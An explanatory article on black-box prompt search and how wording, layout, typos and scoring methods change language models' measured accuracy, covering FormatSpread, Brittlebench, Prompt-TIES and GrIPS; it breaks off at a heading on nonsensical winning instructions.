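# Black-box prompt search and language models' sensitivity to surface form

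## What prompt search is, and what it means to respond to form rather than meaning

Prompt search, which researchers usually call automatic prompt optimization, uses a program to improve the text given to a language model. The program proposes different wordings, measures how well the model does a task with each one, and keeps the wording that scores best. The search doesn't change the model, and many versions of the technique need only the model's answers. Some of the winning wordings make little sense to a human reader, which raises the question of whether language models respond to a text's meaning or to its form.

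### Models, tokens and prompts

A language model is a program that takes in a text and produces a continuation, one token at a time. Its weights, which are numbers fixed during training on a very large body of text, determine the continuation. A token can be a single character, part of a word, a whole word or a punctuation mark, and in English it averages about four characters, according to OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens*. OpenAI's *How to count tokens with tiktoken* splits the phrase "tiktoken is great!" into six tokens, and the space before "is" belongs to the token for "is". The word "red" with a capital, without one, or with a space in front may reach the model as three different tokens, so a change that a reader would barely notice can alter the model's input. A model's vocabulary is the full set of tokens it uses. For the two models in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b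 Model Card* (2025), the vocabulary has 201,088 tokens.

A prompt is all the text that a model receives before it answers. It typically contains an instruction ("Decide whether this film review is positive or negative"), perhaps a few examples with correct answers, and then the question, in this case the review. Prompt search changes the instruction, and sometimes the examples, but not the question. The target model is the model whose answers the search is meant to change.

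### Why most users have no gradient

A gradient is a list of numbers, one for each adjustable quantity in a calculation, showing how fast and in which direction the result would change if that quantity increased slightly. Developers train a model by computing the gradient of its error with respect to every weight, then shifting each weight a little in the direction that lowers the error. They can also compute gradients with respect to the input. The model turns every token into a vector, a list of numbers, and a gradient with respect to those numbers shows which small shift would make the correct answer more probable. Some methods use these gradients to train "soft" prompts, which *Bi-Level Prompt Optimization for Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes as virtual tokens placed in front of the input while the weights stay fixed. These virtual tokens are vectors and need not correspond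 to any words.

Computing a gradient means running the model's calculation backwards from output to input, which requires the weights and the intermediate values. A customer of a commercial model has neither, and can only send text to a company's server and get text back. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt et al., 2024) calls this black-box access, a term from software testing, and contrasts it with white-box access, which includes weights, internal activations and gradients. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) reports that companies often give only black-box access to the outside evaluators who test their models for dangerous capabilities.

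The border between black-box and white-box access is a little fuzzy because some services also return the probability that the model gave to each token. Casper and colleagues count such probabilities as grey-box access, between the two, whereas Kleinkop et al. (2026), in *PromptOps*, list them among the things that white-box techniques exploit. The distinction matters because some searches treated as black-box rank prompts by these probabilities. Ramnath, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Survey of Automatic Prompt Optimization Techniques*, point out that such methods cannot run where the provider withholds the probabilities.

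### The search as an optimisation problem

Let P be the set of prompts that the search may try, M the target model, and (x₁, y₁) to (xₙ, yₙ) a set of labelled examples, each a question x with its correct answer y. Let R be a scoring rule that gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, or something in between where partial credit makes sense. Prompt search looks for the prompt with the highest average score:

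p\* = argmax over p in P of (1/n) Σᵢ R( M(p, xᵢ), yᵢ )

Ramnath and colleagues state the problem this way, as do Zhu, Smyth and colleagues (2026) in *SAGE*, apart from the choice of symbols. Each prompt the program tries is a candidate, and the n examples form the score set. The user cares about accuracy on questions that were not used in the search, so *Localized Zeroth-Order Prompt Optimization* (2024) selects the prompt that scores highest on one set of examples and then evaluates it on a separate test set.

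Nobody can solve this exactly for prompts of useful length. Ramnath and colleagues describe a general scheme in which a program starts from one or more seed prompts, generates candidates from them, scores the candidates and keeps the promising ones. It repeats this process until it reaches a set number of rounds or the scores stop improving.

Prompt search is difficult partly because text is discrete. No prompt lies a tenth of the way from "review" to "comment", so a program cannot improve a prompt's wording in tiny steps. *GRAPE* (2026) searches a continuous space in which each prompt is a point, but it can only score prompts that exist, so it rounds every step to the nearest of 5,014 prepared prompts. The rounding may waste much of a good step.

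The search space is also enormous. A prompt of K tokens drawn from a vocabulary V has |V|^K possible forms, as *Survival of the Most Influential Prompts* (2023) notes. With the gpt-oss vocabulary, ten tokens allow about 10^53 strings and twenty allow about 10^106, nearly all of them nonsense. Zhu and colleagues think these figures exaggerate the problem because, in their view, every method searches among coherent instructions, where similar wordings tend to score similarly. That is a fair description of methods in which a language model writes the candidates, but not of all methods, since *Survival of the Most Influential Prompts* names the entire vocabulary as one of the popular choices of search space.

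Prompt search also costs money, because the program has to run the target model on every example in the score set to score one candidate, and providers charge by the token. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) observe in *How Should a Prompt Optimizer Spend a Tight Budget?* that researchers evaluated existing methods with hundreds to thousands of calls to the target model, and that users have to repeat the search whenever the provider updates the model.

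A prompt's measured score is noisy. A small score set may happen to contain easy questions, and most services pick each token partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers on different runs. The standard error of an average score over s examples is σ/√s, where σ is the spread of the scores on single examples (at most 0.5 when every answer is either right or wrong). On SuperGPQA, a test of graduate-level knowledge, Liu and colleagues found σ to be about 0.48. Ten examples then give a standard error of about 15 percentage points, which is far too large to reliably distinguish two prompts whose true accuracies differ by five points. Reducing the error to two points would take 576 examples for every candidate prompt.

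With a fixed number of calls, scoring each candidate prompt more precisely leaves fewer calls for trying new ones. Liu and colleagues calculate that, with a cap of 250 calls and two new candidates per round, their program completes 11 rounds at 10 examples per candidate but only 4 at 25. Scoring all candidates on the same examples helps somewhat, because a sample that happens to be easy then raises every candidate's score.

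Picking the prompt with the highest score also introduces an upward bias, because luck probably raised its measured score. Zhu and colleagues found this bias when they revised a mental-health chatbot's prompt over eight rounds of live trials. The winning prompts' measured gains compounded to a 29.4% increase in the rate at which users returned the next day. Correcting for the selection reduced the estimate to 13.2%.

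### Surface form and meaning

The surface form of a text is its words, their order, the punctuation and the layout, as distinct from what the text says. A meaning-preserving change alters the surface form of a prompt but leaves the task and its correct answer the same. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) gives the most usable test for such changes. An edit preserves meaning if the expected correct answer stays the same and the edit removes no information needed to reach it. For an instruction, the natural extension is that the new wording must call for the same answer as the old wording to every question in the task.

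Most typos don't change what a question means, but some edits that look equally harmless do. Romanou and colleagues found that splitting words in a phrase such as "greater than" could change a question's logic, and that deleting "of" or "to" could make the relation between two quantities ambiguous. Such cases were rare. The researchers had a language model judge 2,400 questions altered by the four riskiest kinds of edit, and it flagged five. Three human annotators labelled a smaller sample and agreed with the model's judgments 94% of the time.

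The test is whether a reader would take two prompts to mean the same thing. A typo may split one token into several, which makes the two versions quite different inputs for the model, as Romanou and colleagues acknowledge. But a user still expects the same answer to both.

Some papers define a meaning-preserving change differently. *LLM Alignment–Utility Asymmetry under Semantic-Preserving Transformations* (2026) requires that the change be exactly reversible, so that no information is lost, but concedes that reversibility alone does not guarantee the same meaning. Researchers also disagree about additions such as a persona ("You are a tired schoolteacher") or an emotional plea. Romanou and colleagues class them as meaning-preserving because the right answer to a question stays the same. In *perturber* (2026), which describes a tool for generating altered prompts, a language model judged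 whether two versions meant the same thing, and it tended to treat a persona or an emotional frame as a change in meaning. Both positions are reasonable, so a drop in accuracy after adding a persona is weaker evidence of a response to mere form than a drop after deleting a colon.

*perturber* also measures how much the text changed, separately from the verdict on meaning. It uses edit distance, which is roughly the share of characters one would have to change to turn one version into the other. The median ranged from 0.13 for character-level edits to 0.52 for full rewrites. Without this measure, a high rate of "same meaning" verdicts might only show that the two versions were nearly identical.

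How much a model's answers or accuracy vary under meaning-preserving changes is its prompt sensitivity, which for some models and formats is large.

### Two failures that look alike

People who say that a model responds to form rather than meaning may mean either of two nearly opposite things. In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) call a system oversensitive if it treats texts with the same meaning as different, and overstable if it treats texts with different meanings as the same. In their example of overstability, a system that matches words loosely may mistake a sentence saying that Tadakatsu moved to Chicago in 1881 for one saying that Tesla moved there in 1880. Jia and Liang were concerned with the passages a system reads, but the distinction also applies to the instructions it receives.

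For example, suppose a model has to label 100 film reviews and gets 90 right when given the instruction "Decide whether this film review is positive or negative".

- **Oversensitivity.** Someone changes the instruction to "Is this film review positive or negative?" and the model now gets 71 right. The correct label of every review is what it was, and the new wording leaves nothing out.
- **Overstability.** Someone replaces the instruction with "Sort these stamps by country of issue" and puts the same reviews underneath. The model goes on answering "positive" or "negative" and still gets 90 right. A person would have asked where the stamps were.

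The stamp instruction is a spurious prompt, which is readable text that does not describe the task but changes the model's performance on it compared with a prompt that has no instruction. A gibberish prompt instead consists mostly of strings that mean nothing to a human reader.

A test for one of these failures can miss the other. For example, a model that ignored its instructions and labelled the sentiment of whatever text it received would give the same answers however the instructions were paraphrased. Its prompt sensitivity would be zero, so it would look robust, and only something like the stamps would expose the failure. A system can also have both failures, as *AES Systems Are Both Overstable And Oversensitive* (2021) argues of programs that grade essays. As evidence of oversensitivity, it reports that adding as few as three tokens could raise or lower the scores of about 99% of essays.

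Overstability is harder to establish, because the instruction is only part of the prompt. If the stamp prompt also contained three reviews already marked "positive" or "negative", those examples would make the task clear, and a sensible person might follow them and ignore the line about stamps. Even a review without a label hints at the task. The less the rest of the prompt reveals about the task, the stronger the evidence that the model is behaving as if it had received a proper instruction when it hadn't.

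### What the score leaves out

In the formula for prompt search, the prompt p appears only inside M. The scoring rule R takes the model's output and the correct answer, and has no term for whether p is grammatical, true, or about the task. Two prompts that produce the same outputs therefore get the same score, and if the line about stamps produces one more correct label than the accurate instruction, it scores higher. Because senseless strings vastly outnumber sensible ones, a search that can try any string could easily find a senseless one that works.

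Jia and Liang built a search of nearly this kind, although theirs looked for text that makes a system's answers worse. It appends ten random common English words to a passage, then goes through them one by one. At each position it tries 20 other random common words and every word of the question, and keeps whichever most lowers the system's expected score. It uses the probabilities of the possible answers but no gradients. The search didn't require the text to make sense, and it produced gibberish full of words from the question. Across four systems, this text cut the average F1 score, which measures the overlap between the given answer and the right one, from 75.7 to 6.7.

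If the winning prompts read well, something other than the accuracy score made them readable. Readability can come from P, the set of texts that the search may consider. *Localized Zeroth-Order Prompt Optimization* aims to find human-readable text, but its objective measures only the match between output and correct answer, so readability has to come from P. A language model that writes the candidates will tend to make them fluent. The designer can also add a term to the objective that penalises unlikely tokens, as in PIN, a method that Ramnath and colleagues describe. Searches without such limits have returned incoherent winners even when they began from a sensible instruction. Requiring fluency would still not exclude every odd prompt, since the sentence about the stamps is good English.

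## How much wording and format change a model's answers

Prompt search can help only if different prompts for the same task produce different scores. Even a change in punctuation sometimes affects the score.

### A range in place of a single score

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, studied only the layout of prompts that included solved examples. A layout might, for instance, put "Passage:" before each text and "Answer:" before each label, on one line or on two. The researchers wrote a small grammar that generates layouts by varying the separator after a word like "Passage", the gap between fields, the capitals, and the numbering of answer options, but it never replaces "Passage" with another word. All the layouts therefore mean the same thing, and a reader would understand any of them.

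Their program, FormatSpread, samples some of these layouts and reports the lowest and highest accuracy that the model reaches with them. The difference is the spread. Testing every layout on every example would take too many model calls, so the program uses half of its tests to look for the best layout and half to look for the worst. For each layout, it keeps a probability distribution over the layout's possible accuracy. When looking for the best layout, it draws a random value from each distribution, tests the layout with the highest value on another batch of examples, and updates that layout's distribution. Poor layouts soon stop producing high values, so the program runs few tests on them. When looking for the worst layout, it tests the one with the lowest value instead.

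Thompson sampling came within one accuracy point of the true spread in a trial with 320 layouts and 51,200 test answers. A program that tested all layouts equally often came within four points. FormatSpread doesn't need the model's weights, and the first half of its procedure is a prompt search limited to layout.

Sclar and colleagues tried ten layouts on each of 53 classification tasks and found a median spread of 7.5 points across several models. The largest gap was 76 points, for LLaMA-2-13B, an open model from Meta. The larger LLaMA-2-70B was no more consistent. With 320 layouts, its median spread was 17 points and its maximum was 88, while OpenAI's GPT-3.5 had a median of 6 and a maximum of 56.

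One task was to sort short passages into four types of stereotype. Deleting the colons after "passage" and "answer" in the prompt raised the model's accuracy from 4% to 83%. Random guessing would score about 25%, so the prompt with colons must have biased the model towards particular wrong answers. For example, a model that gave one rare label to nearly every passage would score about that low.

The 76-point gap is the worst case among many, and the median is a better guide to what a user would typically see. The spread also grows with the number of layouts tested. Going from 10 to 20 layouts would widen it by at least five points on about 17% of the tasks, so two spreads are comparable only if they come from the same number of layouts.

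Sclar and colleagues also made two successive small changes to a layout and checked whether accuracy moved in the same direction both times. It did in about a third of cases, which is the rate expected by chance. So when a program tries to improve a layout through small edits, the last successful edit is little help in choosing the next one.

Prompt format can reverse a comparison between two models. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led by at least two points under one format, there was a 14% chance that the other led by at least two points under another. Sclar and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers report the range of scores across plausible formats. They accept that someone building a product can pick one format that works and keep using it.

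Other researchers have since varied more than layout. Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, reports that Mizrahi and colleagues evaluated 20 models on 39 tasks, using about 6.5 million instances. They found that paraphrasing an instruction changed both the models' scores and their ranking. A later dataset, DOVE, jointly varies the instruction's wording, the answer labels, the punctuation between parts of the prompt and the solved examples.

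### Typos, padding, personas and paraphrases

Brittlebench, a test suite that Romanou and colleagues built at Meta, tests newer models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, with four kinds of changes to the prompt. Word-level changes add typos and stray spaces, drop function words, and split words or run them together. Padding puts five quotation marks, spaces or line breaks at each end of the prompt. Augmentation adds a persona, an emotional appeal or an explanatory paraphrase. Paraphrasing changes the question's vocabulary, syntax or both, and Romanou and colleagues used GPT-4o to write these versions.

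The altered questions came from six multiple-choice benchmarks covering general knowledge, science, common misconceptions, mathematics and logic. The table gives the loss of accuracy, in percentage points, from the most harmful change in each group. The losses are averaged over the six benchmarks, for prompts without solved examples.

| Kind of change | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 | Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 3.1 8B |
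|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word-level damage | 6.49 | 9.32 | 7.49 | 9.42 |
| Padding | 1.87 | 0.77 | 6.65 | 21.61 |
| Augmentation | 1.56 | 4.75 | 1.88 | 14.78 |
| Paraphrase | 0.38 | 5.66 | 0.88 | 0.00 |

Stray spaces lowered Claude's accuracy the most, from 78.6% to 72.2%. Typos lowered GPT-5's the most, from 74.0% to 64.7%. Paraphrasing hardly changed Claude's accuracy and slightly raised that of the smallest Llama model. Putting quotation marks at both ends of the prompt halved the Llama model's accuracy but lowered Claude's by less than two points.

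These averages are rough because they cover only six benchmarks. Romanou and colleagues estimated the uncertainty by repeatedly drawing six benchmarks at random, with repeats allowed, and recalculating the averages. The 95% intervals are 4.1 to 17.2 points for GPT-5's word-level loss, 0.7 to 12.4 for its paraphrase loss, and 0 to 1.5 for Claude's paraphrase loss. GPT-5 was therefore probably more sensitive to rewording than Claude, but how much more is unclear.

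The word-level changes are also harsh. At the default setting, each word has a 50% chance of getting a typo. The program also inserts a run of up to ten spaces after roughly one character in ten, so a 300-character question gets about 30 of these runs. Few people make this many errors when they type. Two large open models lost accuracy roughly steadily as typos increased, which suggests that ordinary carelessness lowers accuracy much less than the table shows.

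Personas, emotional appeals, paraphrases, split words and extra spaces around punctuation each lowered GPT-5's score by 3.5 to 5.7 points, while padding lowered it by less than one. The first five losses are oddly similar for edits that have little in common, so part of each might come from something else that the altered runs shared. Romanou and colleagues also ran GPT-5 with its reasoning set to the minimum, which may make it look more fragile than it is in normal use.

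Changing the prompt can also change how models rank on a leaderboard. A single change altered the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases. Padding with quotation marks or line breaks affected the ranking most, and spaces around punctuation least. Two changes together usually lowered scores more than one, and some pairs lowered the open model Qwen3-8B's score on MMLU, a test of general and academic knowledge, by as much as 45 points.

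Larger models were only slightly more robust to word-level damage than smaller ones. In the Qwen family the loss fell from 9.3 points at 4 billion weights to 7.5 at 32 billion, and Claude's was 6.5. The commercial models in Brittlebench date from 2025, so its results don't show whether those released in 2026 are any more robust.

### How much of the variation comes from the prompt

A model may get a question wrong because the question is hard or because of the way the question appears on the page. Romanou and colleagues separate the two by putting every version of every question to the model. Let Y be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let cᵢ be the share of versions of question i that the model answers correctly. The variance of Y over all questions and versions then splits exactly into two parts:

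Var(Y) = Var(cᵢ) + average of cᵢ(1 − cᵢ)

The first part is large when the model always gets some questions right and always gets others wrong, so it reflects the difficulty of the questions. The second part is zero for any question the model always gets right or always gets wrong, and largest for a question it gets right half the time. Romanou and colleagues attribute the second part to the prompt and call its share of the total the brittleness score.

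Suppose a model answers four questions correctly under 100%, 100%, 50% and 0% of the versions. It is right 62.5% of the time, so the total variance is 0.625 × 0.375 = 0.234. Only the third question contributes to the prompt part of that variance. It contributes 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, or 0.0625 averaged over the four questions. The brittleness score is 0.0625 / 0.234, or 27%.

The score was about 50% for most of the open models and above 25% for the commercial models. These figures are shares of the total variance, not shares of answers that depended on the wording. In the example, the wording mattered for one question in four, and the score was 27%. If the model improves and always gets the fourth question right, the total variance drops to 0.109 while the prompt part stays at 0.0625. The score then rises to 57%, although the model is more accurate and its answers change as often as before.

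Romanou and colleagues found that the prompt accounted for more than half of the variance on MMLU and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. They suggest that many models are similarly competent on these two tests, so the main difference between the models is their sensitivity to surface form.

The prompt part also contains sampling noise, because Romanou and colleagues ran each version only once. Suppose the model was guessing on the third question and would have been right half the time with an identical prompt. That question would still contribute 0.25, even though its wording had no effect. Separating the effect of wording from noise would require running the same prompt several times. They give the formula for doing this, but assume the noise is negligible and describe their figure as an upper bound. The problem is more serious for GPT-5, because they set Claude to choose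 its most probable token at each step, which removes most of the randomness.

The score can also understate sensitivity, because Y stays at 0 when a change turns one wrong answer into a different wrong answer. It depends on which changes the researchers include, since harsher ones would raise every model's score. Researchers can use it to rank models tested on the same changes, but it isn't a fixed property of any model.

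### Whether the scoring creates the sensitivity

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the reported sensitivity comes from how researchers mark answers. A common method for multiple-choice questions compares the probabilities the model gives to the listed options and takes the most probable one as its answer, without checking its written reply. If a template leads the model to begin its reply with something other than an option, these probabilities may not reflect what it would have written. For open questions, a program typically extracts part of the reply and compares it with the correct text, so it may reject a correct answer that is worded differently.

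Hua and colleagues tested seven models on six benchmarks, with 12 templates for each. The templates differed in the wording of the instruction, the labels on the options and the answer format they requested. The researchers then gave another language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, the question, the correct answer and the reply, and had it judge whether the reply meant the same as the correct answer.

On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates under the probability method, with a standard deviation of 0.28. With the judge, the standard deviation fell to 0.005. The ranking of the four open models also became much steadier, as the average correlation between rankings under two different templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92, where 1 means an identical order.

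Two checks make it unlikely that a lenient judge is hiding real differences. Using GPT-4o-mini as the judge instead gave nearly the same results. On MATH, a set of competition problems, a conventional program that recognises equivalent mathematical expressions produced rankings about as stable as the judge's. Stable rankings seem to depend on careful marking, whether by a model or an ordinary program.

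Earlier work had also found that measured sensitivity depends on the scoring method. Sclar and colleagues found that 24% of single layout changes moved accuracy by at least five points when their program looked for the expected text at the start of the reply, but only 11% when it compared the options' probabilities. Sadrieh also found smaller gaps between templates with the probability method than with a measure of text overlap. But Sadrieh reaches the opposite conclusion to Hua and colleagues and argues that comparing probabilities hides sensitivity, because a user sees what the model writes and not how it ranks a list of options.

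These results are compatible if matching text exaggerates sensitivity most, comparing probabilities exaggerates it less, and reading for meaning exaggerates it least. This ordering is a guess, since the three studies used different models and tasks.

Brittlebench is open to the same objection. Its program extracts multiple-choice answers only from inside a special tag, so a correct answer outside the tag presumably counts as wrong. When the prompt included solved examples and had five quotation marks at each end, Llama 3.1 8B scored 10.7%, well below chance. Most likely the model often failed to answer in the required format.

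The results on HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, have a similar explanation. Word-level damage cut Qwen-32B's accuracy from 37.2% to 0.9%. Romanou and colleagues found that the models copied the split words from the prompt into their code, which then would not run. The intended logic was often still there. A user would notice the broken code, but it is weak evidence that the model misunderstood the task.

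Another experiment by Romanou and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much unreadable answers affect the results for Claude Opus 4.5. They tested whether step-by-step reasoning protects a model against typos, missing function words and stray spaces, and left out questions from which their program could not extract an answer. The three changes lowered Claude's score by 2.8 points without reasoning and 2.4 with it, so reasoning helped very little. In the main results, the same changes lowered its score by an average of 5.1 points. The two sets of results are not strictly comparable, because the reasoning experiment pooled all the questions and so gave the largest benchmarks more weight. Still, unreadable answers may account for a good part of the difference.

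Better marking would not remove all of the sensitivity that Brittlebench found. Hua and colleagues changed only the template around the question, whereas Brittlebench's largest losses come from typos, stray spaces and padding. A model could handle rephrased instructions well and still misinterpret a question in which half of the words have typos. The two studies overlap most on paraphrasing, where Claude's loss of 0.4 points fits the view of Hua and colleagues well, but GPT-5's loss of 5.7 points fits it less well.

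### Stable averages and changing answers

A model's answers can change even when its average score stays the same. Suppose a model gets question A right and question B wrong with one template, and does the reverse with another. Both templates score 50%, so the standard deviation between them is zero, but every answer has changed.

To test their judge, Hua and colleagues had people mark Gemma-2's replies to 50 questions each from ARC-Challenge and GPQA, under all 12 templates. All 12 replies received the same verdict on 86% of the ARC-Challenge questions, but on only 52% of the GPQA questions. For the other 24 GPQA questions, the choice of template changed whether the answer was right. Gemma-2 always chose its most probable token, so random sampling does not explain the changes.

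Hua and colleagues read these figures as further proof that templates have a minimal effect. That is too strong a conclusion for GPQA, where Gemma-2's success on nearly half of these difficult questions depended on the template. Agreement among all 12 templates is a strict test, however, since a single differing reply fails it. A model that guessed afresh each time among four options would pass on about 3% of questions, and Gemma-2 was far more stable than that.

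Whether this matters depends on the purpose. Someone comparing models on a benchmark needs stable averages, which exist once the answers are marked well enough. Twelve templates may be enough, since Hua and colleagues got closely matching results with more than 100 on ARC-Challenge. But a stable average is little help to someone who asks a model a single question, if another phrasing would have produced a different answer.

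Sadrieh measured how much of a template's effect on single questions is lost when scores are averaged across questions. For each question, Sadrieh took the gap between the scores of the best and worst templates, and then averaged these gaps. The gap between the templates that were best and worst overall was 54% smaller than this average. It was more than 70% smaller on ANLI, where the model decides whether one statement follows from another, and on WiC, where it decides whether a word has the same sense in two sentences.

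Few templates were good or bad for every question. Grading errors probably do not explain this, because Sadrieh had trained the models on similar tasks, and they consistently used the correct answer format in the replies Sadrieh checked by hand.

Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, also compared answers question by question, using four families of open models. They measured consistency as the share of a question's versions that receive the model's most common answer, so 1 means the answer never changes. Consistency averaged 0.91 under paraphrasing, 0.93 under spelling mistakes, 0.81 under changes of layout and 0.80 when other symbols replaced the labels A to D.

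In Kamal and colleagues' study, spelling mistakes did about as little harm as paraphrases, whereas in Brittlebench typos did far more harm than paraphrases. The results probably differ because Kamal and colleagues made only small mistakes and kept the text readable.

Half of Kamal and colleagues' datasets asked for opinions or values instead of facts, and the models were less consistent on these (0.79) than on the factual ones (0.85). The gap was particularly wide when the layout changed. An opinion question has no correct answer to keep the model's responses consistent, and Kamal and colleagues suggest that the model may treat the presentation as a hint about how to respond. They conclude that nobody should treat a single answer to a political survey question as a model's stable belief.

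Their most striking figure, a consistency of only 0.41 when the answer options are reordered, should be read with caution. A model's average consistency cannot be lower than its average accuracy, because the most common answer to a question is at least as common as the correct one. On factual questions, consistency under reordering was 0.485, so accuracy would be at most 48.5%. Yet Hua and colleagues measured average accuracies of 83% to 90% on ARC-Challenge, part of one of the three factual datasets, with small models from the same four families.

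Reordering may have hurt accuracy that badly, or Kamal and colleagues may have counted letters instead of the options behind them, which would make a model that chose the same option every time look inconsistent. They describe converting replacement labels back to the original ones, but no corresponding step for reordered options.

### Training a model to ignore the wording

Developers can try to reduce prompt sensitivity by training a model on several phrasings of each task. Sadrieh compared ways of doing this on 48 datasets and tested the resulting models on 11 others, which covered types of task not included in the training. Simply shuffling all the phrasings together gave the best accuracy for three of the four models, but it did not make answers to individual questions much more consistent.

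One possible reason is that different phrasings push the model's weights in different directions during training. Sadrieh calculated a separate gradient for each phrasing of the same examples. For 57% of the weights in Llama 3.2 1B, at least two phrasings had gradients with opposite signs. Because of these conflicts, averaging the gradients in the usual way reduced their size by about a fifth.

The 57% is well below the rate expected by chance. With five phrasings, roughly the average number in the training data, random update directions would produce at least one disagreement on 94% of the weights. The updates from different phrasings had the same general direction but differed in many details.

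Sadrieh proposes two methods for reducing the conflict. Prompt-TIES first sets the smallest fifth of each phrasing's gradient values to zero. For each weight, it then adds up the remaining values and averages only those with the same sign as the sum. Prompt-DARE does the same, except that it removes a random fifth of the values instead of the smallest and enlarges the rest to compensate.

The main measure was the variance of a question's score across templates, averaged over the questions that the model could answer under at least one template. Both methods nearly halved this variance on the two smallest models, which have about 0.6 billion and 1 billion weights. They also reduced accuracy somewhat on the Llama model, but not on the Qwen model.

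On two models with 8 billion weights, the advantage disappeared. Sadrieh had trained all the weights of the small models but used LoRA for these two, a technique that uses fewer computing resources because it trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Sadrieh attributes the result to LoRA, and in support of this, the conflict between phrasings was about as strong in the larger Llama model as in the smaller one. But only the larger models used LoRA, so the experiment cannot separate its effect from that of size. The larger models also varied less to begin with.

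One older approach adds a term to the training objective that penalises a model for giving different output probabilities when the phrasing changes. This made the Llama models more consistent on the kinds of task they had trained on, but not on new ones. Another adds a term that rewards the model for representing different phrasings similarly inside the network, but it rarely did better than shuffling the phrasings.

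More consistent answers are not necessarily more accurate. Sadrieh selected six questions from COPA, a test of cause and effect, that the model answered especially inconsistently after ordinary training with shuffled phrasings. After Prompt-TIES, the model answered four of them the same way under every template, but it always got one of those four wrong.

Even after models were trained on several phrasings, the gap between the best and worst templates was 34% to 57% of a model's average score across all the training methods. Sadrieh scored replies by their overlap with the reference text, so some of this gap may come from the scoring method, but a better prompt might still recover the rest.

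## Searching by editing an instruction and keeping what scores better

The simplest prompt searches start from a human-written instruction, change a small part of it, and keep the change if the target model then scores higher. GrIPS (Prasad, Hase and colleagues, 2022) is an early program of this kind that needs no gradients.

### One round of GrIPS

GrIPS changes the instruction and leaves the rest of the prompt alone. A round has four steps:

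1. A parser, which is a program that analyses grammar, splits the instruction into phrases. "Decide whether this film review is positive or negative" might become "Decide", "whether", "this film review" and "is positive or negative".
2. GrIPS makes five candidates by applying one random edit to each of five copies of the instruction. It can delete a phrase, swap two phrases, replace a phrase with a paraphrase from a small language model, or put back a phrase that it deleted in an earlier round.
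3. The target model answers the 100 examples in the score set with each candidate, and GrIPS calculates each candidate's score.
4. If the best candidate scores higher than the current instruction, it becomes the current instruction. Otherwise the current one stays.

GrIPS runs for at most ten rounds. It stops earlier if the score doesn't improve for a set number of rounds (two in the main experiments).

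The score ignores grammar, so GrIPS would keep "Decide whether is positive or negative" if it scored higher.

This version of the search is greedy, meaning it keeps only one instruction at a time. In the beam-search version, GrIPS keeps the B best instructions after each round and edits all of them in the next. An instruction that ranks third now may lead to the best one later, but a greedy search would discard it. Prasad and colleagues tried a beam of five on GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model from 2019 with 1.5 billion weights. Average accuracy over eight tasks was 48.4% with the original instructions, 53.7% after greedy search and 56.5% after beam search. They also tried a version that sometimes accepts a worse candidate to escape a dead end, but on another model it did no better than greedy search.

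### Why the score includes entropy

GrIPS does not rank candidates by accuracy alone. Its score is

score = balanced accuracy + 10 × H, where H = −Σ p_y ln p_y

Balanced accuracy is the average of a model's accuracy on each label. If the right answer is "no" for 95 of 100 questions, a model that always answers "no" is right 95% of the time, but its balanced accuracy is 50%, the average of 100% and 0%.

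H is the entropy of the model's answers, and p_y is the share of questions to which the model gives label y. H is zero when the model gives every question the same label. With two labels, it reaches its maximum of about 0.693 when the model uses each label half the time.

Suppose one candidate has a balanced accuracy of 60 and its answers are evenly split. Its score is 60 + 6.9 = 66.9. Another has a balanced accuracy of 62, but 90% of its answers are "no". Its entropy is 0.325, so its score is 65.3 and it loses. (This second candidate is possible only if the score set has more of one label than the other. With 50 questions of each, a 90/10 split of answers allows a balanced accuracy of at most 60.)

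The entropy term mostly penalises extreme splits, since a 70/30 split still gets 6.1 of the possible 6.9 points. Prasad and colleagues found that it breaks ties in favour of candidates with more varied answers and helps the search avoid getting stuck. A prompt that makes the model answer "no" to nearly everything is probably a poor starting point, because most small edits to it would leave the answers unchanged. Without the entropy term, GPT-2 XL's accuracy after the search was 1.5 points lower.

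### Cost and gains

A search with five candidates, ten rounds and 100 examples makes up to 5 × 10 × 100 = 5,000 calls to the target model, plus 100 to score the original instruction. A beam of five raises the total to about 25,000. Prasad and colleagues used two OpenAI models trained to follow instructions, InstructGPT babbage and the larger InstructGPT curie. Running the search once on each of eight tasks cost $20 to $25 with babbage and $125 to $175 with curie. They left out the largest InstructGPT model because of the expense.

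Scores are especially noisy when one label is rare. If only six of the 100 answers are "yes", getting one more of those six right raises the balanced accuracy by more than eight points. Using fewer examples saves money but produces smaller gains. For babbage, the gain fell from 4.3 points with 100 examples to 1.0 with 20.

The eight tasks each had two possible answers, such as whether a tweet is positive or negative. On separate test questions, GrIPS raised average accuracy by 9.36 percentage points to 58.9% for GPT-2 XL, by 4.29 points to 60.1% for babbage, and by 2.36 points to 66.1% for curie. Always giving the most common label would have scored 59.8%, so only curie did clearly better than this simple rule. All three models were already small for their time.

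The search still did better than three of the researchers, who spent about five hours rewriting the instructions according to published guidelines. On a smaller set of test questions, their versions raised curie's accuracy from 57.3% to 57.9%, while GrIPS raised it to 59.4%.

Gains were larger on tasks where the model was more sensitive to the instruction. Prasad and colleagues measured this sensitivity as the standard deviation of the candidates' scores in the first round. Its correlation with the eventual gain was 0.94 for GPT-2 XL and 0.75 for babbage. For curie it was 0.51, which could be chance with only eight tasks. A user could therefore run one round, which takes 500 calls, and stop if all five candidates score about the same.

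### Winning instructions that make no sense

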